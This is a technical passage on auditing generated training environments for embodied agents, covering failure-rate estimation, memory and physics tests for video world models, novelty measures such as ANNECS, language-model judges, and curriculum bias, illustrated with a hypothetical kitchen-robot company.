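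Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. Their method identifies conditions it can safely rule out and treats all others as possible failures. The bound held even when the method started from samples that had missed one of the failure regions. In a simulation of one car following another, the method took 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. They estimate that plain sampling would take 3.7 months.

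The guarantee assumes that if a condition causes a failure, any more extreme condition will too. This is reasonable when the condition is how hard the car ahead brakes. It may not hold for a robot in a kitchen, which might collide with a child walking quickly but not with one running, who would already be out of its way.

The company can also test its search on a milder event that plain sampling can measure. Suppose the robot brushes the handle whenever $x$ is above 3 or below $-3$. A search that covers only the positive side would predict 13 or 14 brushes in 10,000 ordinary kitchens, but the company would count about 27. The gap would show that the search had missed something, as long as the missed failure has a milder form common enough to count.

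## Tests of physics and memory inside a running world

A video generator doesn't guarantee that a generated kitchen will keep behaving like a real one, as all the kitchen examples so far have assumed. The pan might disappear from the stove while the robot looks away, or fail to fall when the robot knocks it.

An opening image may show a stove, but it doesn't show whether the burners heat anything or whether the wall would stop a robot. In a frame-by-frame world, there may be no answer until someone acts. If $o_0$ is the opening image, $a_t$ the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the frame that follows, the probability of a whole video is

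$$P(o_1,\dots,o_T \mid o_0, a_1,\dots,a_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(o_t \mid o_0,\dots,o_{t-1}, a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Every factor depends on the actions. The same kitchen may stay consistent while a tester turns slowly on the spot but become inconsistent when the tester walks out and comes back. A failure rate therefore means little unless we know how the actions were chosen, so the unit to audit is a rollout under a stated way of acting, such as a fixed script of key presses or a particular version of the robot's software.

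### Leaving a place and coming back

The simplest memory test is to look at a scene, move away until it is out of view, return, and compare the two views. The world-model benchmark *MIND* (unrelated to the paper of that name on image scores) uses such return trips. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) explains that *MIND* pairs frames at equal distances from the start and end of the trip, which assumes that the model carries out every command exactly. If the camera turns 80 degrees on the way out and 95 on the way back, the paired frames show different parts of the room, and the model appears to have forgotten a scene it may have preserved.

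Xu and colleagues instead reconstruct a cloud of 3D points from each half of the trip and align the two clouds. Even two reconstructions of the same wall never coincide exactly, so the score allows for sampling error:

$$S = \min\left(1, \frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the average distance from a point in the first cloud to the nearest point in the second, and $\sigma$ is the same distance between two random halves of the first cloud. A score of 0.5 means the two visits differ twice as much as sampling error alone would explain. Running the calculation in both directions distinguishes structure that vanished from structure that the model added.

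A model can also score well on return tests by hardly moving. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, correct for this with two other comparisons from the same video: frames equally far apart in time but with no return between them, and frames close together. If $s$ is the average similarity of each kind of pair, the score is

$$\mathrm{NMR} = \frac{s_{\text{return}} - s_{\text{gap}}}{s_{\text{near}} - s_{\text{gap}}}$$

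Suppose the similarities in a kitchen video are 0.80 for the return, 0.60 for the equal gap and 0.90 for nearby frames. The score is (0.80 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60), or 0.67. A nearly frozen video might have similarities of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96. Its score would be 0.5, even though the similarity is only 0.01 higher for the return than for the equal gap. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend reading the ratio together with its numerator.

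On 210 videos, the corrected score correlated at 0.547 with people's ratings of consistency, slightly below the 0.594 for uncorrected similarity. But uncorrected similarity favored videos with less motion much more strongly. DreamX-World-Memo, which comes from the same team as the benchmark, scored highest of the seven models at 0.706.

Poor scores can also reflect errors that built up before the return. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors from poor memory by giving each model a recorded walk through a 3D scene and having it generate only the return. In a second test, the model generates the whole trip. This test matters for agents because good memory helps them little if the world has already degraded by the time they need it. Matrix-Game 3.5 had the best geometry scores of six models for returns to a new viewpoint after a recorded walk, but came seventh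 of eight when it generated the whole trip.

Genie 3, which was given only the second test, scored 0.82 out of 1 for geometry when the camera returned to an earlier view and 0.52 when it showed the same place from a new position. The lower score matters more for a robot, which rarely returns to exactly the same spot. Each score is an average over 30 cases judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash. An automatic check confirmed that the camera had moved, but not that it had followed the right path, so some of the apparent forgetting may be due to the camera taking the wrong path.

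### Hidden objects and unseen changes

Objects can disappear from view even when the camera stays still. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, show a model the first 60 frames of an animation and have it generate the next 60. In one task, two labeled boxes close over different objects and swap places. When the boxes reopen, each object should still be in its own box, so a model that puts the objects back at their original screen positions will fail. Other tasks test solidity, such as whether an object stops at a gap too narrow for it.

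Zhang and colleagues used human judges because vision-language models have systematic gaps in this kind of basic physical knowledge. Twenty people compared pairs of videos, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. Two commercial systems tied for first at 1,723.6, and the team's own model scored 1,679.5. At that gap, raters would prefer either of the top systems to it in about 56% of comparisons. The ratings compare the 14 models only with each other and don't measure how often any of them loses an object, so even the best could fail half the time.

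Moving objects are harder to judge. *World Observer* (2026) points out that automatic judges rate whether an object's reappearance looks natural but can't verify where it went while out of sight. If a cat walks behind a kitchen island, a judge might accept its return at either end.

Processes in a generated world should also continue while out of view. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) tests this by blocking the view, turning off the light or turning the camera away during events such as ice melting. It checks whether the process continued, whether it remained plausible and whether the rest of the scene stayed coherent.

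*WorldFoundry* (2026) recommends testing memory of a scene's appearance separately from memory of the changes that actions cause. For example, a robot might turn off a burner, fetch a plate and come back to find the stove in the same place but the burner lit again. The model would still pass a test that compares only the layout of the room.

A tester with access to a model's internals can look for the point at which the model loses track of an object. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) applies this approach to V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts internal representations of video. The test uses pairs of scenes that differ only in whether an object is present behind a barrier, and measures which scene the model's prediction resembles. In one version of the model, the score for "present" fell from 0.92 to 0.00 between the first and second steps after the object disappeared (each step lasts about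 a quarter of a second). The model's video encoder still registered the object, so the failure was in carrying that information forward.

### Repeating an action and changing one

To test whether an action has reliable effects, the tester restores the same state several times and repeats the action. In a code world, restoring the state may only require copying the database. In a frame-by-frame world, it requires the earlier frames and anything else the model stores, which an online service may not provide. Some variation is legitimate, since a dropped egg can break differently each time, so the tester should compare the spread of outcomes with that of a real or simulated reference.

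In *WMEval*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent matching actions to the Unity game engine and six world models, usually generating each case five times. In a billiards scene, Matrix-Game 2.0 placed the ball an average of 0.45 meters from its correct final position, with a standard deviation of just 0.01. Project Genie's average error was 0.83 meters, with a standard deviation of 0.52. Repeatable results can still be wrong, as in a driving scene where Matrix-Game 2.0 missed by almost 30 meters every time because the car stayed parked while the camera moved past it.

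The tester can also change one action and hold everything else fixed. In one rollout the robot pushes a cup, and in the other it stops just short. The cup should move only in the first, and the refrigerator should look the same in both. Both rollouts should use the same random numbers, because otherwise the refrigerator might change for reasons unrelated to the push. If the tester can't control those numbers, they have to run many pairs and compare the averages.

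Most published action tests are narrower and measure whether the camera follows commands. *WorldMark* (April 2026) argued that benchmarks covered visual quality and memory well but largely overlooked how worlds respond to users. Xu and colleagues estimate the camera's movement from the video, convert it back into key presses and compare these with the commands. Genie 3 matched the commands exactly only 62% of the time in first-person view, although its path scored 88.8 out of 100. A late response followed by an overcorrection can produce nearly the right path, but it would mislead an agent learning what each key does. Errors in the estimated camera movement also count against the model.

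### Momentum and energy

Conserved quantities provide a test that doesn't depend on how a scene looks. For objects with masses $m_i$ and velocities $v_i$, the total momentum and kinetic energy are

$$p = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad E = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2} m_i v_i^2$$

Suppose a billiard ball moving at 2 meters per second hits an identical ball at rest. If the first ball stops and the second leaves at 2 meters per second, total momentum and kinetic energy stay the same. If both balls roll on together at 1 meter per second, momentum is unchanged but half the kinetic energy is lost. Real billiard balls lose much less, so the second outcome is an error that a tester who checked only momentum would miss.

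Friction and outside pushes also change these totals, so Hu and colleagues compare the totals with Unity's values throughout the motion. The average error in the billiards scene was 26.8% for Project Genie and 23.3% for Matrix-Game 2.0, compared with 4.9% for the Unity reference. Measurement error therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap, unless generated balls are much harder to track.

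Visual similarity scores can miss such failures. In a test with liquid in a bottle, HY-WorldPlay's video scored much closer to Unity's than Project Genie's did. But HY-WorldPlay drew the bottle at about half the correct size, so the well-matched background dominated the score. In another scene, Waypoint-1.5 produced the steadiest shadow shapes of the six models, yet the shadows of different objects implied sun directions about 98 degrees apart.

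### Benchmark results

Xu and colleagues say that older benchmarks such as WorldScore and WorldModelBench don't let a tester steer the world as it runs. The table lists five newer benchmarks from 2026.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldRoamBench, by Xu and colleagues | Action response, image quality, physics and memory | 1,006 cases, 12 models | 70.3 out of 100 in first person (Genie 3); 70.7 in third person (Happy Oyster) |
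| R2M-Bench, by Gu and colleagues | Returning to a place | 300 cases, 7 models | 0.706 (DreamX-World-Memo) |
| SceneMemBench, by Si and colleagues | Returning to old and new viewpoints | 660 cases, 8 models | Geometry over a full trip: 0.82 and 0.52 (Genie 3) |
| WROP, by Zhang and colleagues | Hidden objects and solidity | 300 cases, 14 models | Elo rating of 1,723.6 (two systems tied) |
| WMEval, by Hu and colleagues | Motion, liquids, light, and cause and effect | 9 scenes, 6 models | Separate scores for each ability |

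Scores from different benchmarks aren't interchangeable. *Generative World Simulation with DAO and JING* (2026) reports that the JING model scored 81.0 on the full version of another benchmark, WBench, the highest of 15 entries. But Xu and colleagues say WBench's videos last only about 5 to 10 seconds, while their own last up to 60 seconds.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 200 papers and concluded that world models can already replace traditional simulators for interaction and control in some settings, but still fall critically short in guaranteeing physical laws, reporting the state of the world and reproducing long runs. They attribute these failures to the models learning which images tend to follow one another instead of solving equations of motion. Physics was a main contribution of 34 of the papers, compared with 125 for controllability, though these counts measure researchers' attention,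 not the models' ability.

### Genie 4's published limits

According to Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page, visual details and object permanence drift more noticeably in longer simulations, after several complex prompt edits, or when the user moves around a scene. Accurately modeling complex interactions between users, several independent agents and their shared environment remains a research problem. For the kitchen company, this would affect any scene in which a child and the robot reach for the same cup. Continuous interaction is limited to around a minute, so a single run couldn't cover a ten-minute cooking task.

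The Google results above are for Genie 3 or for Project Genie before Genie 4, so they may understate the new model's abilities. The public evidence on Genie 4 is still mostly anecdotal. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects viewers' reports on the launch videos, including one of a castle tower that changed from square to round within about 11 seconds. According to the newsletter, the launch did not include a reproducible physics benchmark, and a few odd clips can show that a failure happens but not how often it does.

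### Failure rates by world type and time

To measure how often failures happen, the company could run one scripted minute in each of its 10,000 kitchens and record the first clear physical error, such as a pan sinking through the counter. These results are invented:

| Kitchens | Failed by 15 seconds | Failed by 30 seconds | Failed by 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 with electric stoves | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
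| 2,500 with gas stoves | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| All 10,000 | 2.9% | 8.3% | 16.5% |

The overall figures suggest a generator that usually works, but most of the gas kitchens fail within a minute. A 15-second test would miss most of those failures. If $P(k)$ is the share of worlds of type $k$ and $F_k(t)$ the share of that type that has failed by time $t$, the overall rate is

$$F(t) = \sum_k P(k)\,F_k(t)$$

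The overall rate therefore depends on the prompts as well as the physics. If the company's two prompt frequencies were swapped, the share of gas stoves would rise to 45% and the one-minute failure rate would rise to about 28%, with no change in the generator.

If a rollout ends at 20 seconds because the robot has finished its task, it provides no evidence about what would have happened at 50 seconds, and counting it as a success would make the failure rate look too low. The company can instead take the rollouts still running without an error at the start of each interval and calculate the share that fail during it. In the table, 43% of the gas kitchens still running without an error at 30 seconds fail in the next 30 seconds.

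Published results show the same danger in averages. The model Lyra 2.0 has a first-person physics score of 51.5 in WorldRoamBench. That is the average of 80.7 for keeping 3D structure consistent, 69.1 for reflections and shadows, and only 4.8 for mechanics, which includes collisions and gravity. These scores also leave out rollouts in which the model didn't produce usable motion.

Xu and colleagues observed that Genie 3 was less likely to let the camera pass through walls when the view included a held object, such as a cup. Telling the model that the viewer was human did not fully remove the difference. An audit that used only views with a visible hand could therefore overstate how solid the walls would be for a robot with a bare camera view.

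How an action is performed can matter just as much. Hu and colleagues tested whether a rolling ball would set off a full chain of toppling dominoes. Project Genie preserved the chain in 3 of 15 rollouts. All three successes came from the five rollouts on one ball path, and all ten rollouts on the other two paths failed. With only ten rollouts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate for those two paths is 26%. The automatic judge passed only 13 of the 15 Unity reference videos, so some of the recorded failures may be judging errors.

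For robot videos, *WorldPhy* (2026) reports scores by type of gripper or hand, number of arms and camera position, because overall averages can't fully describe a model. Estimating each type's failure rate to within five percentage points can take about 385 rollouts, each in a different world. The company could run that many for each of a dozen broad types, but not for each of thousands of narrow ones.

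Memory gets much worse in longer rollouts. In WorldRoamBench, the average first-person memory score fell from 65.4 in rollouts of up to 15 seconds to 41.3 in those of 30 to 60 seconds, while the action score fell only from 82.6 to 79.6. Genie 3's memory score fell from 80.1 to 61.8, and Matrix-Game 3.0's from 73.0 to 29.9. All the physics rollouts lasted 60 seconds, so the benchmark doesn't show whether physics also gets worse over time.

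### Realistic images and usable dynamics

Across the 12 models in WorldRoamBench, first-person visual quality is almost unrelated to physics, with a rank correlation of only about 0.08. Genie 3 ranks ninth for visual quality and first for physics, while SANA-WM-AR ranks first for visual quality but scores 22.9 out of 100 for physics. The visual score measures attractiveness, sharpness and stability. A direct measure of realism might predict physics scores better, because a model must have learned something about how objects move to predict convincing video.

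The evidence from agents is more encouraging, but it concerns geometry more than appearance. Wang and colleagues describe GEM-4D, which trains a video model to track how each point in a scene moves and then converts its videos into robot movements. Success at real manipulation tasks rose from 61% to 81%. The survey presents this as direct evidence that consistent geometry makes a model physically useful, but the conversion step may also have contributed.

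An agent's success inside generated worlds is weaker evidence. The SIMA 2 agent improved in Genie 3 worlds that it hadn't trained in, but the same generator made the training and test worlds. If the agent could walk through walls in both, its score would not reveal the problem.

*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues that when real interaction is expensive, agents should do most of their training and testing in world models, with occasional checks in the real world. The kitchen company could test ten versions of its robot software in generated kitchens and then in a real one. If both tests ranked the versions similarly, the generated kitchens would be useful for choosing a version, even with sizable errors in momentum. If the rankings disagreed, realistic images would not be a reason to trust the generated tests.

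## Measuring novelty as a generator changes

An audit describes the version of the generator that produced the sample. If the kitchen company draws 10,000 kitchens in January and retrains its generator in March, the January results describe a model it no longer uses.

Some systems also change their output between retrainings. The designer model in *SPADE* can consult a memory of its earlier games. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that modifies environments in response to detailed feedback on the agent's performance. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model redesigns its own training environment after every round. It sets the share of maps of each size, how many cells are holes, and how many maps require one agent to wait for another.

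Write $h_t$ for everything such a system has stored by time $t$, including earlier worlds and the agent's results. The output distribution is then

$$P_t(w) = \sum_x \pi_t(x)\, G_t(w \mid x, h_t)$$

Most of the earlier formulas require independent draws from one distribution. A sample of 10,000 worlds from a running system doesn't meet this requirement, because each new world can change the distribution of the next. The company can copy the system, freeze the copy's memory and agent, and draw the whole sample from that state. The results then apply only to that state.

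### New worlds and varied worlds

Diversity is how much the worlds in a batch differ from one another, and novelty is how much they differ from everything the generator made before. A generator that returns the same 24 very different kitchens every month has high diversity but, after the first month, no novelty. If it picks a new kitchen each month and returns 24 copies of it, every batch is novel but has no diversity.

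*The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) compared two ways of changing a simulated online shop, with 50 runs of each. ProEvolve makes planned edits to a graph, while the other method gives a coding agent a free-form instruction such as "add a capability". The free-form method added about twice as many tools per run, but its shops were more alike, as measured by the Jaccard distance between their sets of entities. This distance is 1 minus the share of items that two sets have in common. It averaged 0.805 for the free-form method and 0.979 for ProEvolve.

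### Distance to the nearest earlier worlds

A simple measure of novelty is the average distance from a new world to the $k$ most similar earlier ones:

$$\text{novelty}(w) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d\left(w, w_{(j)}\right)$$

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) used this measure with $k = 5$. POET evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains an agent for each course. The calculation includes an archive of retired courses so that POET doesn't keep rediscovering old ones.

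The original POET measured the distance between courses using hand-picked features such as stump height. The enhanced version compares courses by how the agents rank on them. It runs every agent, including archived ones, on each course and clips the scores to a set range. It then replaces the scores with ranks, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5, and takes the Euclidean distance between two courses' lists of ranks.

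Suppose versions A, B and C of the company's robot finish in that order in one kitchen. Their ranks are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Repainting the kitchen doesn't change the order, so the distance between the two kitchens is 0. If a narrow aisle reverses the order, the distance is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0^2 + 1^2}$, or about 1.41. The method therefore ignores decoration, but it can't distinguish between two kitchens where all three versions fail equally. On the original obstacle courses, it gave the same diversity and difficulty as the hand-picked features but took about 82% more computation.

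Distance to the nearest earlier world shrinks as the archive grows, even if the generator never changes. If aisle widths are spread evenly over a one-meter range, the 101st kitchen's width will differ from the closest earlier one by about 5 millimeters on average. After 10,000 kitchens, the gap will be about 0.05 millimeters. The company can avoid this effect by always comparing each new kitchen with 1,000 chosen at random from the archive, although it will then miss some repeats.

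### Cells filled in an archive

Another approach is to divide the space of possible worlds into cells and count how many new cells each batch fills. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) used this approach for *OMNI-EPIC*, a system in which language models invent tasks for a simulated robot and write the environments as Python code. They embedded each task's description and code, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and laid a 50-by-50 grid over the result.

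In runs of 200 iterations that assumed the robot could learn every task, the full system filled significantly more cells than versions without its archive or its check of whether a task is interesting. But each version had only three runs. An exact form of the statistical test can't give a p-value below 0.05 with so few runs, so the reported significance presumably relies on an approximation.

Faldor and colleagues fitted one grid to the tasks from all the versions, which makes the comparison fair. Refitting the grid every month would move the cell boundaries, which could create or remove apparent novelty. The company should keep January's grid and count any kitchens outside it separately, since those may be the most unusual. It should also report how many cells each month's batch fills on its own, because the running total can't fall even if the generator starts repeating a single kitchen.

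Even an unchanged generator will keep filling new cells for a while. The January sample contained 2,500 types, and the Good–Toulmin formula predicts nearly 120 more in another 1,000 kitchens from the same generator. The retraining has probably added little if 1,000 kitchens drawn from the retrained model with the same prompts contain 120 new types, and a lot if they contain 300.

### ANNECS

Wang and colleagues also introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment counts if it meets two conditions:

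1. When the system creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far, including archived ones.
2. The system eventually solves it.

Suppose the company generates 1,000 kitchens, of which 400 are too easy for its existing robots and 350 are too hard. If its robots eventually learn to handle 180 of the other 250, ANNECS rises by 180.

In the original POET, ANNECS leveled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET it was still rising at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses that took longer to learn. They attribute the original's plateau to its terrain settings, which allowed only a few kinds of obstacle. Enhanced POET generates terrain with small evolving neural networks that can in theory produce any landscape. Because the algorithm changed too, the comparison doesn't isolate the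 effect of the new terrain generator.

Other evidence suggests that the later courses were harder. The researchers picked 15 courses from early, middle and late in the runs and trained new agents directly on each. The new agents solved some of the early courses but did much worse than POET on the middle and late ones.

ANNECS measures the agent as well as the generator. If a faster learner could handle 220 of the same 250 kitchens, the count would rise by 220 without any change in the generator. ANNECS also undercounts recent worlds, which agents have had less time to solve, and it excludes any hazard that no robot learns to handle.

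### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system as one whose output is both novel and learnable to an observer. The observer trains a model on everything the system has produced up to time $t$ and uses it to predict a later item, $T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the prediction error. The output is novel if

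$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be a later item that is harder to predict. The output is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that seeing more of the history always makes a given later item easier to predict.

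A novelty score based on distance isn't enough, because it can keep rating random noise as new. In the earlier example of kitchen floors, each of the 400 tiles is randomly red or white. After 10,000 floors, the next one will still differ from its nearest predecessor in about 160 tiles, although a robot has nothing more to learn from it.

The noise eventually stops being novel under Hughes and colleagues' definition. An observer who at first expects 80% of the tiles to be red needs about 529 bits on average to encode a floor. Once the observer learns that the colors are equally likely, the average falls to 400 bits and stays there.

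Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels. Its output can stay surprising, but it isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The table gives invented prediction errors for three generators.

| Generator | Model trained on month 1, tested on month 5 | Model trained on month 1, tested on month 6 | Model trained on months 1–4, tested on month 6 |
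|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| Random noise | 401 | 401 | 400 |
| Arbitrary new channel every month | 50 | 60 | 60 |

A rise from the first column of numbers to the second is evidence of novelty, and a fall from the second to the third is evidence of learnability. No finite audit can show that either property will last forever, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness over a limited period. They estimate that AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, remained open-ended for about a month of training.

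They add that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". Programs that learned Go by playing themselves kept finding strategies new to human experts, yet researchers later beat such programs with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. A kitchen generator could likewise stay open-ended for years without producing a gas leak.

### Language models as judges of novelty

Many recent systems use a language model to judge whether a new task is interesting, an approach that *OMNI* (2023) introduced. In OMNI-EPIC, the model compares each new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive. Faldor and colleagues also proposed ANNECS-OMNI, which counts an environment only if a language model also judges it interesting.

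For the full OMNI-EPIC system, ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI gave identical results, so the judge rejected none of the tasks the robot had learned. A similar judge had already screened those tasks before training, so this isn't strong evidence that they were all interesting. The counts also depend on software that decides whether the robot succeeded, and that software agreed with human raters only 72.7% of the time.

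*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) used a similar judge for written tasks. The Vendi score of its archive rose more slowly in later generations, but the system still added 71 tasks in generation 45, about as many as in earlier generations. Dai and colleagues argue that the judge detects differences in meaning that the embeddings do not capture. The judge may also have become too lenient as the tasks grew more alike. Removing the novelty filter only slightly reduced the share of benchmark questions that at least one of eight trained models could answer, from 69.0% to 68.6%.

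*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that language models tend to avoid rating research ideas as "not novel", which is some direct evidence of leniency. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) studies how unstable such judgments are and tests small changes in wording, such as asking which idea "is novel" instead of which one reviewers judged novel.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 proposed kitchens are new, and a judge accepts 95% of the new ones and 30% of the repeats. It will accept 430 kitchens, more than half of them repeats. The company can measure both acceptance rates on kitchens that people have labeled, then estimate the share of new kitchens with the correction used earlier for mislabeled stoves: (0.43 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 20%. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) similarly checked its automatic measures against three people's labels for 300 attempts at machine learning problems.

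### Rewards for novelty and shared blind spots

Rewarding novelty can increase diversity. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025), the novelty-seeking versions of a training method produced tasks that were further apart in an embedding. A baseline that only chose which existing tasks to practice trained on far fewer distinct tasks. In *Habitats*, Bolouri (2026) evolved reward programs for agents in four simple environments. The system tests every agent under every reward and uses the results to decide which rewards to change. The agents' final behavior was 1.8 times as diverse as when the rewards were mutated directly and 2.5 times as diverse as when they were generated independently.

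But a generator can raise its score on these rewards without producing useful variety, as it can with EvoEnv's bonus for novel embeddings. Faldor and colleagues note that earlier attempts to optimize measures of interestingness had pathological results. The company should therefore keep a second embedding and some human ratings out of training. If the rewarded score rises but novelty by these other measures doesn't, the generator has probably learned to exploit the score.

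Errors can also accumulate when accepted worlds become training data. In *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026), a language model designs neural networks and trains on its own accepted designs, which expanded the training set from 1,698 examples to 2,038. The novelty filter compares the code's text, so it could accept a familiar design written in an unfamiliar way.

The judge may also share the generator's blind spots. In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), the same model, GPT-5.5, proposes changes to environments, implements them and checks their effects. OMNI-EPIC uses an Anthropic model to generate tasks and an OpenAI model to judge them, but using different developers' models may only partly solve the problem. In *Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), nine models from different developers wrote environments independently and converged on some of the same designs.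 The plans of Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 were especially alike.

Even an unbiased judge evaluates only the worlds that the generator proposes. If the generator never makes a kitchen with a wheelchair user, the judge has no such world to accept or reject. The company needs an outside reference, such as its written specification, to notice the omission.

### Comparing one audit with the next

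Environment Duels includes a useful template for repeated audits. Nine language models each wrote ten environments, then revised them after seeing how the others had played. The revisions had to keep the task and the mapping from random seeds to starting states. All nine models played the same four seeds of every environment before and after the revisions. Without hints, their pass rate fell from 84.9% to 78.5%. Because the players and seeds stayed the same, the revisions probably explain most of the fall.

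The company can apply the same idea by keeping a fixed set of prompts and their frequencies. Suppose that between audits it retrains the generator and swaps its two prompt frequencies. The new model puts gas stoves in 15% of apartment kitchens, up from 10%, and in 50% of farmhouse kitchens, down from 60%. The overall shares are:

| Generator | Old prompt frequencies | New prompt frequencies |
|---|---|---|
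| Old | 25% | 45% |
| New | 25.5% | 39.5% |

If the company compared only the old system with the new one, it would see the share rise from 25% to 39.5% and might credit the retraining. With the old prompt frequencies, the retrained model raised the share by only half a percentage point. Two audits of 10,000 kitchens each couldn't reliably detect that difference, since its 95% margin of error would be about 1.2 points. The share changed more for individual prompts, but in opposite directions that mostly cancelled out, so the company should compare the results prompt by prompt. It should also draw a second sample with its current prompts to learn what the robot will train on.

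The company should also keep the embedding network, the grid and the sample size fixed. If it has to change the embedding, it can recalculate January's scores from the stored kitchens. For worlds made of code, it can store the programs and random seeds. For a frame-by-frame generator, it can store videos and actions, but it would also need the old model to try new actions in the old worlds. An outside auditor who uses an online service may lose access to that model after an update.

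Stored samples can also reveal changes in a judge. Each month, the company could mix 100 January kitchens with 100 new ones, without telling the judge which are which, and have it compare each with the same set of earlier kitchens. If the January kitchens' ratings rise, the judge has changed. Novelty scores don't show what has disappeared, so the company should also check whether the kitchen types that were common in January still appear.

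Frequent audits will produce some false alarms. If the company ran 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% level on an unchanged generator, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. It can use a stricter threshold, or check any apparent change on a fresh sample before acting on it.

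## What the agent meets in training and learns from it

The experience distribution, the mix of situations the agent meets in training, depends on the generator, the filters, the curriculum and the agent's own behavior. An audit that samples only the generator therefore doesn't measure it.

As before, $P(w)$ is the output distribution. Write $f(w)$ for the chance that world $w$ passes the filters, and $c(w)$ for its curriculum weight, which is how often the agent trains in $w$ relative to other accepted worlds. The share of training rollouts that take place in $w$ is

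$$T(w) = \frac{P(w)\,f(w)\,c(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(w')\,f(w')\,c(w')}$$

Suppose 1% of the company's kitchens have a wet floor, every kitchen passes the filters, and the curriculum replays wet kitchens 20 times as often as the rest. Wet kitchens then make up about 17% of training (0.01 × 20 / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99)). A kitchen's share depends on the product of how often the generator makes it, how often it passes the filters, and how often the curriculum replays it, so if any of these is zero, the agent never trains on that kitchen.

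Inside each world, the agent's behavior takes over. If $L(w)$ is the average length of a rollout in $w$, and $d(s,a \mid w)$ is the share of that time the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, then the share of all training time spent that way is

$$E(s,a) = \frac{\sum_w T(w)\,L(w)\,d(s,a \mid w)}{\sum_w T(w)\,L(w)}$$

Both $L$ and $d$ change as the agent learns. A robot that learns to steer around puddles gets less and less practice at driving through them.

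### Curricula that favor worlds with room to improve

Many curricula use prioritized level replay, in which the training system keeps a buffer of worlds it has already tried and gives each a score for how much the agent might still learn there. Part of the time it tries a new world, and otherwise it replays one from the buffer. The score usually comes from the agent's surprise at each step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

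Here $r_t$ is the reward just received, $V$ is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. A positive value means things went better than the agent expected.

One common rule ranks the worlds by score and replays each with probability proportional to 1 divided by its rank. In a buffer of 100 kitchens, the top kitchen would get about 19% of the replays and the bottom one about 0.2%, while equal treatment would give each 1%. The rule can therefore easily make a world appear about twenty times as often as it would under equal treatment, even if nobody chose that ratio.

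Regret-based design favors worlds where the agent has high regret, which is the best score any agent could get in a world minus the score this agent gets. If the best possible score in a kitchen is 90 and the robot scores 85, its regret is 5. If the best possible score in another kitchen is 60 and the robot scores 20, its regret is 40, so the curriculum ranks that kitchen higher. An impossible kitchen produces zero regret because no agent could do better, so this rule avoids it.

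The best possible score is usually unknown. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) explains that an early method called PAIRED used a second agent's score in its place, and later methods used the average of the positive surprises. The paper also describes a weakness known as regret stagnation. Suppose a knife lies in one of two closed drawers and the robot may open only one. An agent that knew which drawer held the knife would always succeed, but the robot can't beat 50%. Its regret stays high, so the curriculum keeps returning to that kitchen even though the robot has nothing left to learn there.

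### Wrong beliefs about hidden facts

According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis on such methods, their benefits come "at the cost of biased data". The bias does little harm when the agent can see the relevant fact, since a robot looking at a gas stove doesn't need to know how common gas stoves are. If the robot can't quite tell whether the floor ahead is wet, though, it needs to know how common wet floors are.

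Suppose a faint shine appears on 90% of wet floors and 10% of dry ones. In homes where 1% of floors are wet, about 8% of shiny floors are wet. In the replayed training mix, where 17% of floors are wet, about 65% of shiny floors are wet. A robot trained on that mix would learn to cross every shiny floor very slowly because that is sensible in training, but it would then be needlessly slow in a customer's home.

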